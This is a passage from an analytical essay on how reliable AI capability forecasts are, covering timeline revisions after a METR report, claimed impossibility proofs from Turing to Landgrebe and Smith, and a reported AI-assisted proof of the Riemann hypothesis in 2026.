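The olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The typical superforecaster expected AI to reach a gold-medal score in 2035, and the typical expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached one in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems.

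These four bad misses aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four questions wrong. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions, so the experts' lead on AI doesn't show that they forecast better in general.

The olympiad also shows how little Popper's argument rules out. In 2022 nobody had written the problems for 2025, so nobody could have known how to solve them. But "AI will win gold by 2025" was a clear prediction, and a few people thought it likely. It is less clear whether any of them knew it. Suppose one forecaster based this prediction entirely on programs that write proofs in a formal language for a computer to check. The systems that reached gold in 2025 worked in ordinary language instead, so the forecaster, though perhaps justified, would have been right partly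 by luck.

A good forecasting record can also mislead. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of his collaborators, says the story could pass for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. That is impressive for such a detailed forecast, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember the ones who turned out to be right.

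### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had.
- In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
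- In August 2026, the group's forecasts became slightly earlier again.
- In November 2026, they became much earlier.

The November change followed a report by METR. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4 percent.

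All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030.

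The group reached its dates by several methods. Extending recent progress in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which ideas to pursue, gave July or September 2027. Extending the uplift that staff report gave mid-2028, and extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. The group's full model, limited to the versions that fitted METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If METR's estimate or the staff's reports are too high, several of the dates are too early.

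How far a surprising report should change a forecast depends on how reliable the report is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster is 80 percent confident in a slow model, under which the reported speed-up had a 4 percent chance of happening, and 20 percent confident in a fast one, under which it had a 40 percent chance. If the speed-up is certainly real, the probability of the slow model falls from 80 percent to about 29 percent. If evaluators would have had a 30 percent chance of reporting the speed-up even if it weren't real, the probability falls only to about 69 percent.

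Outsiders can't easily tell which case they are in. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's report because it was commercially sensitive. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

Others have drawn weaker conclusions from the same report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks many people changed their minds too much in November, partly because they had changed them too little before.

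### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to forecasts of this general kind in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the probability of a car accident by counting past accidents, and astronomers can use a well-tested theory to calculate the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth. But nobody has past AI catastrophes to count, or a theory from which to calculate the chance of one. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes it look more reliable than it is.

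They also argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't carry over to rare disasters. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Suppose there were 20 independent risks of this sort. The chance that none of them would happen is 54 percent if each has a 3 percent chance, and 93 percent if each has a 0.38 percent chance. Even if nobody saw any of the 20 happen, that would favour the lower estimate by less than 2 to 1, and there aren't 20 such cases to check.

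The objection is much weaker for forecasts that a capability will arrive by a near date. Their probabilities are often nearer the middle of the scale, where a modest number of results can separate good forecasters from bad ones. If one person gives each of ten events a 60 percent chance, another gives each 20 percent, and six of them happen, the results favour the first by about 46 to 1. The tournament's olympiad question was resolved within three years, and the result counted against nearly all the forecasters.

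Another reply is that governments act on some estimate of the probability even when they decline to state one. A government that makes no preparations for AI that can do research is acting as if the chance were small. If its officials state a probability, other people can at least argue with it and check it later. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still say that a government shouldn't impose burdensome rules based on a number that another well-informed person would put ten times lower.

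Their objection is stronger against predictions of the Superhuman AI Researcher than against predictions of next year's score on an index. No machine has ever taken over its own development, so there are no past cases to count. The theories linking present speed-ups to that point are new, and the group that relies on them most found in November that its own model had gone badly wrong. The milestone is also hard to check because it depends on what a company would rather do, and no company is likely to dismiss its researchers to find out.

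Sarah Moss's view that a credence can be knowledge doesn't make these forecasts knowledge. Lifland and Mowshowitz have read the same report and put the chance on opposite sides of 50 percent. One of them may have better judgment, but neither has evidence that would show an impartial reader why the other's number is wrong. Both present their claims as probabilities, and the claims look like reasonable opinions held with some confidence.

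A forecast like theirs can be reasonable and still not come true. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, warns against treating such predictions as assurances and against dismissing the people who made them if 2027 passes without the milestone. Suppose one group gives the milestone a 60 percent chance in 2027 and another gives it 10 percent. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours the second group by 90 to 40, or a little over 2 to 1, so the first group would deserve to lose some credibility but not all of it. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the first group by 6 to 1.

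Someone may have to act before it's clear who was right. Mowshowitz advises against any plan that depends on whether the milestone comes in 2027.

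## Can anyone know that a system will never acquire a capability?

Unlike a forecast for 2027, a claim that machines will never do something can't be confirmed by waiting. To know that it is true, someone needs a reason that covers every future machine and every method people might invent. The reason people offer is usually a mathematical proof, a law of nature, a long record of failure, or the fact that nobody can imagine a method.

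### What a proof excludes

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that there are jobs no computer can do. The usual modern version of his argument is about determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this correctly for every program and every input. A programmer could use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. D then runs forever if H's answer is yes, and stops at once if the answer is no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H's answer says it will do. H is wrong about D in either case, so no such program can exist.

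People therefore know that no computer will ever do what H was supposed to do, however fast computers become. But the proof excludes only a program that is right about *every* program. Engineers use software that is right about many programs and gives no answer for the rest. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with limited memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and a larger computer could in principle detect which, though even 1,000 bits of memory allow 2<sup>1000</sup> states.

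The proof doesn't imply that people can do the job either. According to Big Questions Online's *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers* (2013), the logician Kurt Gödel remarked in a 1939 lecture that Turing's result showed a machine could never replace the human mind. That conclusion also requires that a human mind can settle every case, which nobody has shown.

In an older example from geometry, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. Archimedes already had a method that works if the straightedge has two marks on it.

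### Transformers that answer at once

People can draw a false prediction from a true theorem. Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) begins from earlier proofs that transformers can't solve some simple problems for inputs of every length if they must answer immediately after reading the input. These problems include determining whether a route connects two points in a network and keeping track of five cups while someone swaps them around. Each swap starts from the result of the one before, so a long enough game seems to need more sequential steps than a fixed number of layers can provide.

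These results depend on standard conjectures in computer science that few experts doubt. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also failed at problems modelled on the results. Someone in 2023 might have concluded that language models would never reason reliably through long sequences of steps.

But a model doesn't have to answer at once. It can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and use them as it continues. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds for an input of length n:

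| Number of intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a fairly small class, which excludes the routes and the cups |
| Proportional to log n | Slightly more at most, and still not the routes |
| Proportional to n | The cups, and any other task that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

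In their proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that transformers with no limit on their chain of thought can imitate any Turing machine. In principle, these transformers have only the limits that all computers have, such as being unable to solve the halting problem.

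These positive results also have conditions, since they concern a slightly idealised transformer. They establish that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, and the number of steps might be too large to be practical. So the results showed only that the earlier theorems were no reason to think language models would never learn to do such reasoning.

### Learning to behave like a person

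A more ambitious argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in various situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia wants a program of limited length that behaves at least slightly more like a person than chance would allow. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

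Pr[A(s) is in B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B<sub>s</sub> is the set of things a person might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, n measures how complex the situations are, and ε(n) is a small margin. If a person might do any of 10 things out of 1,000 possible behaviours, a random choice is right 1 percent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to be right only slightly more often.

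Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is out of reach:

1. Suppose some fast method could solve Ingenia's problem.
2. Then a fast method could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, either some short program predicts a source of data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to say which. One could run Ingenia's method on the data and see whether the result beats chance on new samples.
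3. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022, under standard assumptions, that no fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance.
4. So no fast method can solve Ingenia's problem.

A method is fast in this sense if the work it requires grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If the work instead doubled each time n rose by one, a computer doing 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need about a second when n was 60 and about 40,000 years when n was 100.

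Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. Radboud University repeats the claim without a time limit in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, its announcement of a 2026 paper by van Rooij and Guest.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that step 2 of the argument switches to a different problem. Ingenia's method has to learn from human behaviour. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, it would have to learn from any source whose samples a computer can generate quickly, including codes designed to prevent prediction. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore succeed with human behaviour and fail with codes. The proof establishes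 only that no fast method can learn from every source, which computer scientists already knew.

Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would apply to labelled photographs. It would then rule out learning even to tell light pictures from dark ones. It would also rule out learning to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks had learned to do that by 2012.

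Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, including encryption, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for such procedures, and that learning might become much easier if the data included what they wrote down. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy hasn't proved that machines can learn to behave like people, but the prediction that they can't doesn't follow from the theorem it was based on.

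Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises a different difficulty for people who think minds are physical. A physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable. This objection is stronger against claims about all physical processes than against claims about learning from data, because evolution didn't learn from a record of human behaviour.

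### Gödel's theorem and the mind

Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some true sentence. Roughly, that sentence, G, is "This system cannot prove G." In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine is equivalent to a human mind, because a person can see that G is true but a machine that follows the system's rules can't prove it. Christian Research Institute's *Who's Afraid of HAL?* quotes his conclusion that Gödel's theorem seems to prove "that Mechanism is false". The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument and proposed that human thought depends on a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate.

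The usual objection is that people can see that G is true only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody could tell this just by inspecting a system complicated enough to match a mind. People can often prove that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, but a machine can prove that too. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book, notes that no argument that thinking is uncomputable is as generally accepted as the halting proof.

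Even if Lucas were right, a machine could still prove the theorems that mathematicians publish. Those theorems nearly always follow from standard axioms, and a program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually reach a proof of each one. The obstacle is time, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

Some people have instead cited that obstacle to deny that a system will ever acquire a capability. *Opinion 100*, by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, reports the computer scientist Avi Wigderson's view that computers can check a proof quickly but could never find one quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can find *every* proof of reasonable length, but a fast method might still find many interesting ones, as human mathematicians do.

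### Laws of nature and complex systems

A law of nature can rule out a result regardless of the method people use. Lifting a 50-kilogram robot three metres takes at least 50 × 9.8 × 3 = 1,470 joules, so no robot of that weight will climb a staircase that high using only a battery that stores 1,000 joules. Fallibilists can say that people know energy is conserved, even though physicists could in principle be wrong about it.

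In *Non-Computable You*, the engineer Robert Marks (2026) denies just as strongly that AI will ever have creativity or understanding, comparing this claim with the impossibility of trisecting an angle and of perpetual motion. Wantzel's proof supports the claim about angles and the conservation of energy supports the one about perpetual motion, but no accepted theorem or law is about creativity.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have tried to supply a principle of this kind, first in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

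1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, like the weather and unlike clockwork.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so their past is not a fair sample of their future.
3. Mathematical models can capture such systems only in part.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models.
5. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

They explain "non-ergodic" with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 percent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, the average has grown about 130-fold, while the typical player has about half a percent of the original stake.

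A few lines of arithmetic describe this gamble completely, so a process can be non-ergodic and still be described mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems are much less regular. Even if they are right, step 5 doesn't follow. Machine learning is guaranteed to perform well only when new cases resemble the training data, but it may still succeed without that guarantee, just as people learn from a past that differs from their future.

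A machine might also behave intelligently without being a model of a brain, much as an aeroplane flies without being a model of a bird. Landgrebe and Smith think intelligence requires the whole system, because drugs and brain diseases disrupt intelligence. This is good evidence that people need a working brain to be intelligent, but weak evidence about machines that don't have one.

They accept that flaws in AI benchmarks don't prove their thesis, but they predict that machines won't cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. They published this on 9 October 2026. Six weeks later, an AI model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, with a proof nobody had written before. One proof doesn't demonstrate general intelligence, so it doesn't refute their main thesis, but this prediction looks wrong.

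### When nobody can think of a method

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars, but never their chemical composition. Chemical analysis then required a sample, and nobody could get one from a star. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen found that each element gives off light at its own frequencies when heated, and that many dark lines in sunlight fall at the same frequencies. Chemists could therefore identify elements in the Sun without a sample. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of those lines two decades before Comte wrote, but nobody yet knew that they could reveal the Sun's composition.

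Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made a similar mistake in September 1933. He told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Physicists were then splitting atoms by firing protons at them, which used far more energy than it released because nearly all the protons missed. Rutherford was right about protons, but he drew a conclusion about every method. The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of another method. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, the reaction would keep itself going. Szilard didn't know of an element that would do this, but in December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons split uranium. Four years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining reactor.

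In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford calls the general difficulty the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated every rival they can think of. That is a good argument only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. Present scientists are probably in the same position.

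Stanford was writing about theories, but the argument that no method will work because none we can think of would work has the same structure. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone gives a 40 percent chance that a known method will produce some capability, a 20 percent chance that only an unknown method will, and a 40 percent chance that nothing will. If research then rules out every known method, the chance that nothing will work rises to 40/60, or about 67 percent. Someone who overlooked unknown methods would put it at 100 percent.

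Critics of Stanford reply that science today has far more people searching for alternatives than in Comte's time, so scientists may miss fewer of them. Stanford's argument also doesn't show that an unknown method exists in any particular case. For example, the alchemists never found a chemical method for making gold because there wasn't one. And forecasters can fail to think of obstacles as well as methods, so the same problem weakens confident predictions that a machine *will* acquire a capability.

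### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that AI research kept having early success with simple problems and then getting stuck, for example in translation. He developed his explanation in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), arguing that researchers assumed thinking consists of applying rules to symbols, whereas people rely on practical skill and a sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody can fully write down as rules.

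Much of Dreyfus's argument held up. Researchers spent decades writing rules by hand but failed to give programs ordinary common sense, and most of the field eventually turned to systems that learn from data. He was also right that the founders' forecasts were too optimistic.

Dreyfus did worse when he argued from how people do a task to what a machine would need. Good chess players notice a promising part of the board without examining every move. Dreyfus thought that programs without this ability would face too many possible continuations to search. He later protested that he had never said computers couldn't play good chess, only that they didn't yet. But the program Mac Hack beat him in 1967, and thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching up to 200 million positions a second.

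Dreyfus also held that a machine would need something like a human body and way of life to handle everyday language. Language models now translate and hold conversations without either, so he was wrong about what machines can do. Part of his claim may still be right, because people dispute whether the models understand what they write.

Dreyfus's criticisms were strongest against a particular method, because he could explain why it kept failing. The record of failure alone could not support a conclusion about neural networks, because few of the failed projects had used them. In the 1990s, Dreyfus thought that neural networks escaped some of his objections, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do.

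### The Riemann hypothesis

In May 2024, Mind Matters, a website that defends human uniqueness against claims about AI, published the claim that a good theorem requires true novelty, which "just cannot be created by computers or by any machine" (Mind Matters, 2024). In an earlier interview on the site, Marks said that a computer would never be creative (Mind Matters, 2022).

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians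 confirmed the proof the next day using several checking programs.

The checks show that the theorem is true, but not who had which ideas. For that, people depend on Alpöge's testimony, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says that he was combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding real one. He says Claude then far outpaced him and made a suggestion that he expects will astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, but he also had an obvious reason to claim more of the credit himself.

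According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating saw many familiar ideas in an OpenAI model's October proof of a weaker result. But at first glance, the November proof looked completely different to him.

If novelty means a new idea that helps to prove an important theorem, the May 2024 denial is false. Its defenders could say that nothing a machine produces counts as novel, but then no theorem could count against them, and the denial would no longer be a prediction about what machines can do.

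Mind Matters' *Is AI Truly Creative?* (2025) proposed a clearer test, in which an AI must solve a long-standing open problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, without human guidance. Alpöge guided Claude, so the proof doesn't strictly pass. But the article claimed only that AI was not creative "for now", which is much easier to defend than "never".

Past failure would have been a poor guide here. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had gone 166 years without proving the Riemann hypothesis. From that record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 168 chance (about 0.6 percent) of a proof in the next year. The rule treats every year alike, but no earlier generation had such models. Even a recent failure by Claude was misleading. Scientific American reported in August that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and quickly given up, though it raised the share of zeros known to lie where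 the hypothesis predicts from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. The full proof came three months after that report.

Several well-informed people had avoided predicting "never". In Quanta Magazine's 2020 article *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that computers had never solved a hard problem on their own, which is a claim about the past. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* judged in August 2026 that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians, but its outlook covered only the short term. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain open until 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested in October that people and AI might prove it by 2050. These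 dates now look too late, but none of the people who gave them had said a proof was impossible.

Turing's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program will stop, but people can still know that a particular program never will. For example, a programmer can write a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops only if it finds one. Because the theorem has been proved, we know that this program will never stop.

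### Denials that nobody remembers

Comte and Rutherford are famous examples because they were wrong. The Irish Times' *Will mathematicians be replaced by computers?* recalls that people were once confident a computer would never beat a chess grandmaster. Boston Review describes an argument circulating among mathematicians that begins by noting that people said AI could never solve Go, and then it did. People who cite such examples seldom mention those who correctly said that nobody would ever build a perpetual motion machine or trisect every angle with a compass and straightedge.

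This selection can badly distort the apparent failure rate. Suppose 20 of 100 denials turn out to be wrong. If readers hear about 15 of the wrong ones and only 5 of the others, three-quarters of the denials they know about have failed, although the true rate is one in five. The lack of a deadline adds to the problem, because there is never a day when anyone can declare a correct denial right.

A fair count would need a list of denials compiled in advance, with the grounds for each. Without one, past mistakes are a reason to examine the grounds of a new denial, not to assume that it will also turn out to be wrong. For example, no AI will ever be the program H, no matter how many famous conjectures AI models help to prove.
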